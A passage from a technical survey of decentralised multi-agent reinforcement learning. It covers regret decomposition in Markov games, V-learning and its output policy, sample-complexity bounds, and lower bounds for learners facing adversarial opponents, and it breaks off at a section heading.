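Fix a player $i$, an episode $k$ and a Markov comparison policy $\mu$. Consider a series of hybrid policies, where hybrid $h$ follows $\mu$ for the first $h$ steps and the player's actual policy $\pi_i^k$ after that. Hybrid 0 is what the player did, and hybrid $H$ is $\mu$ itself. Hybrids $h-1$ and $h$ differ only at step $h$: both follow $\mu$ before it and $\pi_i^k$ after it. The difference between their values is therefore the advantage of $\mu$'s choice at step $h$, averaged over the states to which $\mu$ leads. Adding up the $H$ differences gives

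$$V_i^{\mu\times\pi_{-i}^k}-V_i^{\pi^k}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s d_h^{k,\mu}(s)\,\Big\langle \mu_h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_{i,h}^k(\cdot\mid s),\;Q_{i,h}^{\pi^k}(s,\cdot)\Big\rangle .$$

The weight $d_h^{k,\mu}(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ if player $i$ follows $\mu$ while the others play as they did in episode $k$. The regret against $\mu$ is the sum of this expression over all episodes.

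If the weights were all 1, the sum over $k$ for a given $s$ and $h$ would equal the regret of the local copy of Hedge, which is small. But the weights vary with $k$, and Hedge's guarantee does not cover a weighted sum.

The player cannot correct for this by feeding the weights to the copies, because it does not know them. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* that the weights belong to the benchmark policy, which depends on how the whole run turns out. The weights also depend on the transition probabilities and on what the others do at earlier steps, so they shift whenever the others change policy. Step 1 is an exception, since every episode starts in $s_1$. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove the same identity for history-dependent comparison policies, with whole histories in place of states, and treat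 the unknown weights as the main added difficulty compared with matrix games.

A single shift in the weights can make the weighted regret large even when the local regret is small. Suppose that at some state and step, action $a$ is worth 1 and $b$ is worth 0 for the first 5,000 episodes, during which $\mu$ never reaches the state. For the next 5,000 episodes the two values swap, and $\mu$ always reaches the state and plays $b$. Each action is worth 5,000 in total, and Hedge, tuned for 10,000 rounds, collects 4,999.5, so its local regret is 0.5. But Hedge collects nearly all of this in the first half. In the second half it still favours $a$ because of $a$'s accumulated lead, and it collects about 29 while $\mu$ collects 5,000, so the weighted regret is about 4,970.

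Hedge is a follow-the-regularised-leader method, and Erez and colleagues point out that such methods can have linear regret even when the total change in the weights stays below a constant. They use a different update that works when the weights change slowly, and Yorulmaz and colleagues make the weights change more slowly by using smaller step sizes early in the episode. The weights also change little over the run if the other players' policies change little.

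### An opponent with a coin

In the last example a learner could have saved itself by forgetting old episodes. In the next one that doesn't help.

Before each two-step episode, player 2 flips a coin and plays the result, Heads or Tails, at both steps. At step 1 the learner chooses L or R. If the coin shows heads, L leads to a state $x$, and action $a$ gives reward 1 there. If it shows tails, R leads to $x$, and action $b$ gives reward 1 there. All other rewards are 0. The learner sees the state but not the coin.

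Say that 5,000 of 10,000 episodes come up heads, and that the learner plays uniformly at random throughout. The local regrets are as follows.

- In $x$, action $a$ is worth 1 in the 5,000 heads episodes and $b$ is worth 1 in the 5,000 tails episodes. Uniform play is worth 1/2 every time, also 5,000 in total, so the regret is zero.
- At step 1, reaching $x$ is worth 1/2, since the learner plays uniformly there. L reaches it in the heads episodes and is worth 2,500 in total, R reaches it in the tails episodes and is also worth 2,500, and uniform play is worth 2,500 as well. The regret is again zero.

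The learner reaches $x$ half the time and then picks the right action half the time, so it earns 1/4 per episode on average, or 2,500 in total. The fixed policy "L, then $a$" earns 1 in every heads episode and 0 in every tails episode, for a total of 5,000. The learner's regret is therefore 2,500, or $K/4$, although neither local learner has any regret.

The decomposition shows where the 2,500 comes from. The step-1 terms cancel, since L is worth 1/4 more than uniform play under heads and 1/4 less under tails, with weight 1 both times. The terms in $x$ would cancel too, but for the weights:

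| Coin | Weight of $x$ under "L, then $a$" | Advantage of $a$ over uniform play in $x$ | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | +1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

A player who follows L reaches $x$ only under heads, where $a$ is always right. The local learner in $x$ also counts the tails episodes, in which that player would have been elsewhere. Updating only in episodes where the learner itself reaches $x$ makes no difference, because a uniform player reaches $x$ equally often under heads and tails.

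Hedge doesn't play uniformly in every run. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, two copies of Hedge, one at each step, stay close enough to uniform play to earn about 2,480. If the flips are random, they tend to earn more than 2,500, because the copy at step 1 drifts towards whichever first action suits the action that the copy in $x$ currently favours, but the local guarantees don't ensure this. Hedge over the four whole policies is certain to earn at least 4,916, since its regret is at most $\sqrt{5000\ln4}\approx83$.

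### When the others change only the rewards

Suppose now that the other players can change player $i$'s rewards from episode to episode but have no influence on the transitions. The probability that $\mu$ reaches a given state is then the same in every episode, so the weight comes out of the sum over $k$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)=\max_\mu\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s d_h^{\mu}(s)\sum_{k=1}^K\Big\langle \mu_h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_{i,h}^k(\cdot\mid s),\;Q_{i,h}^{\pi^k}(s,\cdot)\Big\rangle\le H^2\sqrt{\tfrac K2\ln A}.$$

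The inequality holds because the $Q$-values lie between 0 and $H$, which limits each local regret to $H\sqrt{(K/2)\ln A}$, and because the weights at each step add up to 1. For 10,000 episodes of the game with 10 states, the bound is 5,900, the same as for Hedge over $2^{100}$ policies. With 1,000 states, the bound for Hedge over whole policies would rise to 59,000, while this one would stay at 5,900.

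This setting is called an "online Markov decision process". In one of Even-Dar and colleagues' examples, a shop manager decides each period how much to order. The manager can model customer demand, and so how the stock will change, but prices and storage costs vary for outside reasons. Their algorithm, MDP-E, runs a learner such as Hedge in each state, as above, though in one long run without episodes. The average regret after $T$ steps is of order $\tau^2\sqrt{\ln A/T}$, where $\tau$ measures how long the effects of an old policy linger after a change. The proof requires the learners to change their strategies slowly, because a new policy takes time to affect which states are visited. It also uses the fact that the comparison policy's long-run distribution over states does not change over time. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) derives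 a discounted version, in which the global regret is at most the sum of the local regrets divided by $1-\gamma$.

Some games have this structure. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies games in which each player has a state that only they can influence, but their rewards depend on everyone. For games where players affect one another's rewards but not the transitions, Erez and colleagues prove that their algorithm's swap regret grows only like $\ln K$ under full feedback if all players use it.

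Another group of algorithms works on the weights directly. A policy's occupancy measure lists the probability of each state and action at each step, and its inner product with the rewards is the policy's expected reward. If the transitions are fixed, the achievable occupancy measures form a fixed convex set, and the player can run a regret-minimising algorithm over that set. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, explain that this fails when transitions change because the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each episode and the set keeps changing.

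Regret can still be kept low if the transitions change only a little. Jin, Liu, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt K+C$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures how far the transitions depart from fixed ones over the whole run. In the coin example, only one transition per episode is affected, but $C$ still grows in proportion to $K$, so the bound does not guarantee sublinear regret.

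Schlisselberg and colleagues handle that case by letting the learner remember what happened at the steps where transitions can change. With the coin, this splits $x$ into "$x$ after L", which can occur only under heads, and "$x$ after R", which can occur only under tails. The learner in each one therefore soon finds the right action, and the player then earns 1/2 per episode whatever it does at step 1. The general method tracks two quantities. The first is the probability that the player's own policy produces a given sequence of remembered events if the transitions allow it, which doesn't vary between episodes. The second is the probability that the transitions do allow it, which varies, but the player can estimate it and include it in the rewards. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games such as poker, also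 reduces global regret to local regret. There too, a player who remembers its own past actions can include the other players' influence on which situations arise in the local rewards.

If transitions can change at $\Lambda$ known steps, Schlisselberg and colleagues' regret bound against history-dependent policies is of order $HS^{\Lambda}\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states and 2 actions, each additional changing step multiplies the bound by about 14. In a general Markov game, the other players may influence every transition, and *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that regret against an arbitrary opponent can then be exponential in $H$.

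### Independent Q-learning

Researchers were running independent learners in shared environments long before this analysis existed. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid, each with its own copy of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single agent. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent adjusts this estimate:

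$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\beta\Big(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Tan's hunters chose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\theta}$, where a high "temperature" $\theta$ makes the choice more random.

Tan relied on a theorem by Watkins and Dayan that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process. On average, the update pulls $Q$ towards

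$$(\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_bQ(s',b).$$

Like Shapley's recursion, $\mathcal T$ has exactly one fixed point, a set of estimates that it leaves unchanged. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\beta$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and $Q$ converges to that fixed point.

When the other players are learning, $r$ and $P$ become the induced $\tilde r^{\,k}$ and $\tilde P^{\,k}$, which change with $k$, and so does the fixed point. In the open-and-shut game with $\gamma=1/2$, if player 2 always plays Left with probability 0.9, player 1's fixed-point values in the open state are 1.24 for Top and 0.72 for Bottom. If that probability changes to 0.1, the values become 0.96 for Top and 1.80 for Bottom. Q-learning may follow a fixed point that moves slowly and eventually stops, but player 2 is also responding to player 1, so there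 is no reason for the fixed point to stop. In this game, it can't stop if both players end up always choosing their highest-valued action, because the equilibrium requires player 1 to mix. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) remarks that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen and incorrect when everyone is learning at once.

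Tan's own results were mixed. When one hunter could catch a prey alone, independent hunters eventually performed as well as hunters who shared what they had learned, though they took longer. When a catch needed two hunters, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. With two prey on the grid, the hunters often chased different ones, and their performance kept fluctuating. Hunters who could see each other started more slowly but soon did much better. Tan's explanation is that the independent hunters ignored each other because they could not tell whether a partner was nearby. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a partner who keeps learning from the effect of a state description that leaves the partner out.

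In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite Tan's experiments as an early example of independent learning failing to converge. They identify the changing environment as the main difficulty. In two-player zero-sum games, they overcome it by having each player update its estimates of the states' values more slowly than its estimates for individual actions.

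## How does V-learning reach equilibrium with every player learning alone?

V-learning puts a small learner in every state at every step, and it handles the unknown weights that make local regret misleading after training rather than during it. The players then replace the policies they were playing with a new joint policy assembled from pieces of old episodes. In this new policy the weights are fixed numbers that every player can compute, so low regret in each state is enough to make the policy an approximate equilibrium.

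Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu introduced V-learning in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games. Jin and colleagues extended it to games with any number of players and any rewards.

### The training algorithm

For every state $s$ and step $h$, a player keeps a count $N_h(s)$ of its visits, an estimate $\overline V_h(s)$ of the reward still to come, and an adversarial bandit algorithm. The last of these is a rule like Exp3, which chooses among the player's own actions, uses only the reward of the action taken, and has low regret however the rewards come about. Its current mixed strategy is the player's policy $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$. The estimates start at the largest possible value, $H+1-h$, and the policies start uniform. At each step of each episode, the player does the following:

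1. Draw an action $a_h$ from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)$, play it, and observe the reward $r_h$ and the next state $s_{h+1}$.
2. Add one to $N_h(s_h)$ and call the new count $t$.
3. Move the value estimate towards what just happened, plus a bonus $\beta_t$:
$$\tilde V_h(s_h)\leftarrow\tilde V_h(s_h)+\alpha_t\,\big(y-\tilde V_h(s_h)\big),\qquad y=r_h+\overline V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})+\beta_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$
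4. Cap the estimate at its largest possible value: $\overline V_h(s_h)\leftarrow\min\{H+1-h,\ \tilde V_h(s_h)\}$.
5. Tell the bandit algorithm for $(s_h,h)$ that action $a_h$ earned
$$\rho_h=\frac{r_h+\overline V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})}{H}.$$

The estimate after the last step is always zero. Jin and colleagues write line 5 as an equivalent loss, $1-\rho_h$. No line refers to another player, and a single agent can run the algorithm in an ordinary decision process.

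In the open-and-shut game, player 1's estimates start at 3, 2 and 1 for the three steps, in both states. Suppose the first episode starts with Top against Left, which pays 1 and shuts the game. The bandit for the open state at step 1 receives $(1+2)/3=1$. Top against Right, which pays 0 and leaves the game open, would have given it $(0+2)/3=2/3$. If the estimates for step 2 later settle near the equilibrium values, 1/2 for shut and 5/6 for open, the same two outcomes give about 1/2 and 5/18. These are the top row of the matrix that Shapley's recursion produced for step 1, divided by $H=3$. So the bandit ends up playing the matrix game that backward induction would have produced, although the player sees only one entry at a time.

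The learning rate $\alpha_t$ makes the estimate a weighted average of everything observed at earlier visits. After $t$ visits, the $n$-th visit has weight

$$w_{t,n}=\alpha_n\prod_{j=n+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j),$$

and the weights add up to 1. They lean heavily towards recent visits. With $H=10$ and 1,000 visits, the last 61 carry half the weight and the first 500 together carry about 0.05%. A plain average would give those first 500 half the weight, which would be a mistake, because they relied on next-step estimates that were still close to their starting maxima.

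The bonus is $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^3A_i\iota/t}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\iota=\ln(mHSAK/\delta)$ for a guarantee that may fail with probability $\delta$. It deliberately keeps the estimate too high, so that the learners at earlier steps steer the player back to rarely visited states. With ten players, ten states, ten steps, ten actions, ten million episodes, $\delta=0.01$ and $c=1$, the bonus exceeds 10, the maximum total reward of an episode, until a state has had about 3,000 visits at that step.

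The bandit algorithm has to meet an unusual requirement, because its regret must be low under the weights $w_{t,n}$. Let $x^n$ be its strategy at the $n$-th visit and $g^n(a)$ the expected value of $\rho_h$ for action $a$ at that visit. Jin and colleagues need, with high probability and for every $t$,

$$\max_a\sum_{n=1}^{t}w_{t,n}\Big(g^n(a)-\langle x^n,g^n\rangle\Big)\le C\sqrt{\frac{HA\ln(A/\delta)}{t}} .$$

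The factor $H$ appears under the root because, after weighting, only about $t/H$ visits count. Jin and colleagues achieve the bound with a variant of Exp3 that divides by $x(a)+\gamma$, for a small $\gamma>0$, instead of $x(a)$. This limits the effect of a single unlucky draw. If the player takes an action once in a thousand visits and earns nothing, Exp3 lowers the action's score by 1,000, but with $\gamma=0.01$ the score falls by only about 91.

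### Why the number of players hardly matters

Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. A learner that estimates the value of every joint action in each of 10 states and 10 steps needs a table with $10^{12}$ entries, and has to try each joint action at least once to fill it in. A V-learning player in the same game stores 100 value estimates and 1,000 action probabilities.

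The small tables suffice because, to achieve low regret, a player needs to know only how well its own actions do on average against the other players' behaviour. The bandit algorithm measures this directly, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, however many opponents influence them. The number of players enters the bounds only through the logarithm $\iota$, because the guarantee must hold for all players at once.

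Independent Q-learning also has small tables, with one entry for each of the player's own actions. But each entry averages over the times the player tried that action, and the opponents may have behaved differently when it tried another, so comparing two entries can be misleading. V-learning avoids the comparison by keeping one value per state and choosing actions with an algorithm built for changing rewards.

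### The output policy

Training leaves behind a record of the strategy in use at every state and step in every episode. The players then play the game as follows. Before the first step they draw an episode number $k$ uniformly from 1 to $K$. At each step $h$:

- they look at the current state $s_h$ and find the $t$ visits to it at step $h$ that came before episode $k$;
- they draw one of these visits, the $n$-th with probability $w_{t,n}$, and set $k$ to the episode in which it happened;
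- each player draws an action from the strategy it was using in that episode.

At the next step they repeat this with the new $k$. Since $k$ falls every time, a single run might use a strategy from episode 9,000 at step 1, one from episode 8,700 at step 2 and one from episode 8,650 at step 3. (If there are no earlier visits, the players can do anything, such as play uniformly.)

In the coin example, the uniform learner earned 1/4 per episode, while "L, then $a$" would have earned 1/2 because reaching $x$ after L revealed the coin. Under the output policy, player 2 draws a new past episode at step 2. About half the past visits to $x$ happened under heads and half under tails, so reaching $x$ after L no longer helps predict player 2's next action. "L, then $a$" now earns 1/4, the same as the learner, and no other policy earns more.

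### Why low regret in each state is now enough

Write $\hat\pi^k$ for the output policy when it starts a step with episode number $k$. Suppose player $i$ deviates while the others follow $\hat\pi^k$. Let $k_n$ be the episode of the $n$-th visit to $s$ at step $h$. With probability $w_{t,n}$ the others play their strategies from episode $k_n$ and continue from there with $\hat\pi^{k_n}$. The best that player $i$ can do is therefore at most

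$$\max_a\sum_{n=1}^{t}w_{t,n}\,\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}^{k_n}}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a,a_{-i})+\max_{\mu}V_{i,h+1}^{\mu\times\hat\pi_{-i}^{k_n}}(s')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The expression is an upper bound because it lets the deviating player find out which $n$ the others drew before it continues, and extra information can't hurt.

The weights $w_{t,n}$ depend only on the number of visits, whereas the weights in the training regret depended on a benchmark policy. The output policy sets $w_{t,n}$, so they are the same for every deviation, and they match the weights in the bandit's regret bound.

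The rest of the proof by Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last step. Suppose that at step $h+1$ the estimates $\overline V$ are at least what the best deviation earns. Then replacing the inner maximum by $\overline V_{i,h+1}^{k_n}(s')$ does not decrease the sum, and its terms become $H$ times the expected rewards passed to the bandit. By the regret bound, the best fixed action earns only slightly more than the player's actual choices, and the bonus covers both this difference and the sampling noise. So the estimate at step $h$ is also at least what the best deviation earns.

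A second set of estimates follows the same update with the bonus subtracted, and stays below what the player earns under the output policy. The players never compute it. It is there so that the gap between the upper and lower estimates, $\Delta_h^k$ at the state reached in step $h$ of episode $k$, limits the gain from deviating. Summing over episodes gives

$$\sum_{k}\Delta_h^k\le HS+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\sum_{k}\Delta_{h+1}^k+C\sum_{k}\sqrt{\frac{H^3A\iota}{N_h^k(s_h^k)}} .$$

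The first term accounts for states with no earlier visits. The factor $1+1/H$ comes from the learning rate, which gives each visit a total weight of exactly $1+1/H$ across all later estimates. Over $H$ steps, errors therefore grow by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than $e$. With plain averages, the first visit would receive a total weight of $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, about 9.8 over 10,000 visits, and this growth could compound at every step.

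In the last term, a state with $N$ visits contributes at most $2\sqrt{H^3AN\iota}$, so all the states together contribute at most $2\sqrt{H^3SAK\iota}$. Summing over the $H$ steps and dividing by $K$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{H^5SA\iota/K}$ on what any player can gain by deviating from the output policy.

### How many episodes it takes

The players thus reach an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE after a number of episodes of order

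$$\frac{H^5SA}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, and the same number suffices for a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. For the ten-player game with 10 states, 10 steps and $\epsilon=1$, the formula gives ten million episodes before constants and logarithms. The best earlier method for general-sum games, a centralised one, needs order $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\epsilon^2$, or $10^{16}$. An eleventh player with ten actions would multiply that figure by ten and leave the V-learning figure almost unchanged.

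No algorithm can use fewer than order $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning is within a factor $H^2$ of this lower bound. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ to the learning rate and expect that a sharper regret bound could remove the other. V-learning has no advantage for a single agent, since ordinary Q-learning needs $H^4SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and the best methods need $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$.

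To reach a CE, V-learning needs a bandit algorithm with low weighted swap regret at each state. This algorithm's regret bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt A$, which raises the number of episodes to order $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$.

No comparable result is possible for Nash equilibria with many players. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, cite a proof that any algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in the number of players $m$ in the worst case, even in one-step games. Because this barrier concerns samples, it would remain even if Nash equilibria were easy to compute.

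### Where the players need a shared seed

All players see the same states, so they have the same visit counts and the same lists of past episodes. If they also start with the same random seed, they draw the same $k$ at every step without exchanging another message. Jin and colleagues count this as one round of communication, at the start of execution. The players don't use the seed while learning.

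In a general-sum game, the players need a shared random draw. Suppose two drivers took turns at a crossing during training, as in the earlier matrix-game example. A shared draw from the training record keeps them taking turns, which is a CCE, whereas separate draws amount to each driver tossing a coin, which is not a CCE.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can make their random draws separately, without a shared seed, for the same reason that they can average their strategies separately in matrix games. A player who deviates gives up the common signal, so the most it can earn by deviating is the same with or without a shared seed. If neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating when they share a seed, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ when they don't.

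The output policy takes a lot of memory, because player $i$ has to store its strategies from all $K$ episodes, or $HSA_iK$ numbers. For zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues offer a version in which the value estimates never increase. Each player can then average its past strategies in every state into one Markov policy, a table of $HSA_i$ numbers. At the end of training, the players have to tell each other in which episode each of their estimates last changed, so this version is not fully decentralised.

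### Simpler and parallel versions

Two other groups reached similar results around the same time. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* uses online mirror descent, another family of regret-minimising methods, as the learner in each state. Song and colleagues adapted the 2020 algorithm to both CCE and CE.

Their CE algorithm uses the Blum–Mansour construction, which runs $A$ copies of a learner. Under bandit feedback, the player draws one copy, plays an action from that copy's distribution, and updates only that copy. With weighted regret, however, the right update depends on when the player will next draw the same copy, which the player can't know. Song and colleagues therefore have every copy propose a fresh distribution at each visit, and discard the proposals of the copies that the player doesn't draw.

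*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removes the weights. It splits the visits to each state at each step into stages whose lengths grow by a factor of about $1+1/H$, so for $H=10$ the first stages last 10, 11, 12 and 13 visits. The value estimate stays fixed during a stage. At the end, the player replaces it with the plain average of that stage's results plus a bonus, and resets the bandit to uniform play. Since every visit in a stage counts equally, ordinary unweighted regret is enough, and the player can use Exp3 with the small $\gamma$ and its existing proof. The output policy is also simpler, because at each step the players draw uniformly from the visits in the previous stage.

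Each estimate then uses only the latest fraction of the data, of order $1/H$. But the original learning rate has much the same effect, and the bounds match.

| | Learner in each state | Episodes for a CCE | Episodes for a CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Follow the regularised leader, weighted | $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Song and colleagues | Follow the regularised leader, weighted | $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^6SA^2/\epsilon^2$ |
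| *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* | Mirror descent, weighted | $H^6SA/\epsilon^2$ | not covered |
| Mao and colleagues | Exp3, restarted at every stage | $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$ |

### Markov output and large state spaces

V-learning's output is history-dependent, because the episode number that the players hold at step $h$ depends on the states they passed through earlier. This makes the output awkward to store, and awkward to check because the best response to it need not be Markov. The SPoCMAR algorithm, from *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), learns a CCE in which the joint action depends only on the state and the step. Backward induction would easily find such a CCE in a known game, so the difficulty is in exploring an unknown game well enough to find one.

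The number of samples SPoCMAR needs grows only linearly with the number of players. However, its number of episodes grows as $1/\epsilon^3$, so halving the error takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for V-learning. Unlike in V-learning, the players also need shared randomness during training, because they explore by jointly following correlated policies found earlier. The policies have to depend on the step. The same paper proves that in discounted games without a last step, finding a CCE that ignores the step number is intractable, even with two players.

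All these bounds grow with $S$, so they don't help when there are too many states to visit. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) and Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin (2023) replace the tables with linear functions. Each player describes a state and its own action by a list of features. Both papers assume that the player's values are linear in those features whatever Markov policies the others use. The number of episodes needed then depends polynomially on each player's number of features, and not on the number of joint actions.

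A separate bandit for every state no longer works here, because most states never come up twice. Both papers use policy replay, in which the players rerun old joint policies to collect fresh data against opponents whose policies are fixed. This produces a Markov CCE in a number of episodes that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, which also improves on SPoCMAR for small tabular games. Replay requires the players to synchronise, so training is less decentralised than in V-learning.

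### Aggregative games

In an aggregative Markov game, a player's immediate reward depends on the state, its own action and a summary of the other players' actions, such as their total. Electricity pricing is the standard example, because a household's bill depends on its own consumption and total demand, regardless of who the other consumers are. Transitions can still depend on the joint action in any way.

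*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* adapts the stage-based algorithm by making the next stage longer when the aggregate has fluctuated a lot. Its bound, $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$, is the same as for general games, so the aggregative structure brings no proven gain.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, from November 2026, makes more use of the total. It assumes that each player knows its own reward function and can work out the others' total after every step. The player can then calculate the immediate reward each of its actions would have earned, including the ones it didn't take. The player also forecasts the next round's immediate rewards from the totals seen so far in the stage, as in optimistic Hedge. It can't tell which state another action would have led to, so it uses Exp3-style estimates from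 the action it took for the future part of the reward.

The resulting regret bound within a stage is strictly smaller than with bandit feedback alone, but the overall number of episodes is of the same order as before for both CCE and CE. This is expected, because the immediate reward is at most 1 out of a possible $H$ at the first step, and the player still has to learn the rest by trial. If the total also allowed players to forecast future rewards with an error of order $1/\sqrt A$ relative to their range, the stage bound would no longer depend on the number of actions. In simulations of an electricity grid, players had less to gain by deviating from the learned policies than from those of earlier stage-based methods.

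### What the guarantee leaves out

V-learning does not guarantee low regret for the policies that players use during training. Every result above concerns the output policy, which the players run only after training and which differs from anything they played. In the coin example, the uniform learner has no regret in any state and no profitable deviation from the output policy, yet its regret over the training run is $K/4$, a quarter of a point per episode. A company that used V-learning to set prices in a live market would earn its money with the training policies, and the theorems would not bound how much it was losing.

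The average of the training policies is not guaranteed to be close to a CCE either. Its distance from a CCE is the same quantity as regret, so a player with high regret could gain by deviating from it.

Players can still behave well during training. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* reports that in a two-player, two-step fishing game, training rewards settled at about 19.2 to 19.5 per player, though it notes that the theory doesn't guarantee this. A variant of V-learning keeps Nash-value regret low against any opponent, but the Nash value is a weaker benchmark.

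Foster and colleagues proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can give every player low regret in all general-sum Markov games, so a better analysis of the same algorithm would not close the gap in general. For games without episodes, *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an open question whether decentralised learners with partial feedback can have sublinear regret even against Markov policies.

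## Can one player keep regret low against any opponent?

V-learning's guarantees assume that every player runs it. Suppose instead that one player, the learner, follows an algorithm and the others act however they like. They may know the algorithm, watch the learner's past actions and change their policies before every episode. The learner can treat them as a single opponent whose action is the combination of all their actions.

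In a matrix game, Hedge and Exp3 keep external regret low against any opponent. In a Markov game, no algorithm can do this in general, and the exceptions depend on what the learner observes and the benchmark used to measure its regret.

### A combination lock

If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, its regret can be at least of order $\min(\sqrt{2^HK},K)$. The proof in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* uses a game that works like a combination lock.

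At every step there are two rooms, 0 and 1, and the learner presses button 0 or button 1. Before each episode, the opponent flips a coin for every step to decide which room is the right one. The learner starts in the right room with probability one half. From the right room, one button leads to the right room at the next step and the other to the wrong room. From the wrong room, both buttons lead to the wrong room at the next step. At the last step, the learner receives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the right room and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the wrong one. No other step gives a reward.

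The correct button is set by a fixed secret code $x_1,x_2,\dots$ of zeros and ones. At step $h$ it is $x_h$ in room 0 and $1-x_h$ in room 1. A fixed Markov policy that follows the code stays in the right rooms whenever it starts in one, and earns $\tfrac12$ per episode on average. A policy that gets any part of the code wrong earns $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

The opponent chose the right rooms with fair coins, so the room numbers the learner sees look like fair coin flips whatever it does. Each episode therefore tests a single code, and the only evidence about it is one noisy reward at the end. The learner faces a bandit problem in which every code is an action.

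With 20 choices that matter (the construction adds a step at each end), there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ codes. If $\varepsilon=1/4$, a learner that plays 100,000 episodes has less than a 10% chance of ever trying the right code, so its expected regret is at least 22,600 out of a possible 25,000. In a longer run, the opponent can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ to make the difference harder to detect. After 100 million episodes the lower bound is of order 10 million, or 0.1 per episode, and it takes about ten billion episodes to fall to 0.01 per episode. Each extra step doubles the number of episodes needed to reach the same bound per episode.

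The opponent can be simple. It uses four actions (keep the room number, change it, change it only if the learner presses 1, change it only if the learner presses 0), plays a Markov policy within each episode, and ignores everything the learner has done.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

A learner who sees those four actions can open the lock quickly. The opponent lets the button matter only in the right room, so the opponent's next action shows whether the last press was correct. The learner can therefore work out the code one digit at a time.

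Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help in every game. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves exponential lower bounds for a learner who sees every action. In its games the two players effectively take turns. At odd steps only the learner's action matters, and at even steps the opponent's action is a choice of next state, so the learner gets no more information from seeing the action than from seeing the state.

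An opponent that controls the state transitions can imitate any environment with a hidden state by remembering what has happened in the episode and drawing the next state with the probabilities that environment would have used. Learning in such environments can take exponentially many episodes. Liu, Wang and Jin conclude that in a game with a constant number of states and actions, regret against the best Markov policy can be of order $\min(K,2^H)$, even if the opponent uses the same history-dependent policy in every episode. If the opponent instead draws a policy at random from a list of $H$ Markov policies, the bound is still $\min(K,2^H)/H$. The learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process only when the opponent keeps to a single Markov policy.

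Computation is a separate obstacle. Liu, Wang and Jin show that it remains even if the learner knows the game, sees the opponent's whole policy after every episode, and knows the short list of Markov policies from which the opponent draws. A simplified version of the argument uses a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "$z_1$ is true, or $z_4$ is false, or $z_7$ is true". In each episode the opponent first picks a condition at random. The learner then sets the variables one after another, and as soon as one of the settings satisfies that condition, the opponent ends the episode with a reward of 1.

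If some assignment satisfies all the conditions, the fixed policy that follows it earns 1 in every episode, so a low-regret learner must average close to 1. With 50 conditions, a policy that averages more than 0.98 must sometimes produce an assignment that satisfies all 50, so an efficient low-regret learner would also solve the puzzle efficiently. The puzzle is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, and few researchers expect a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

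### Seeing the opponent's policies

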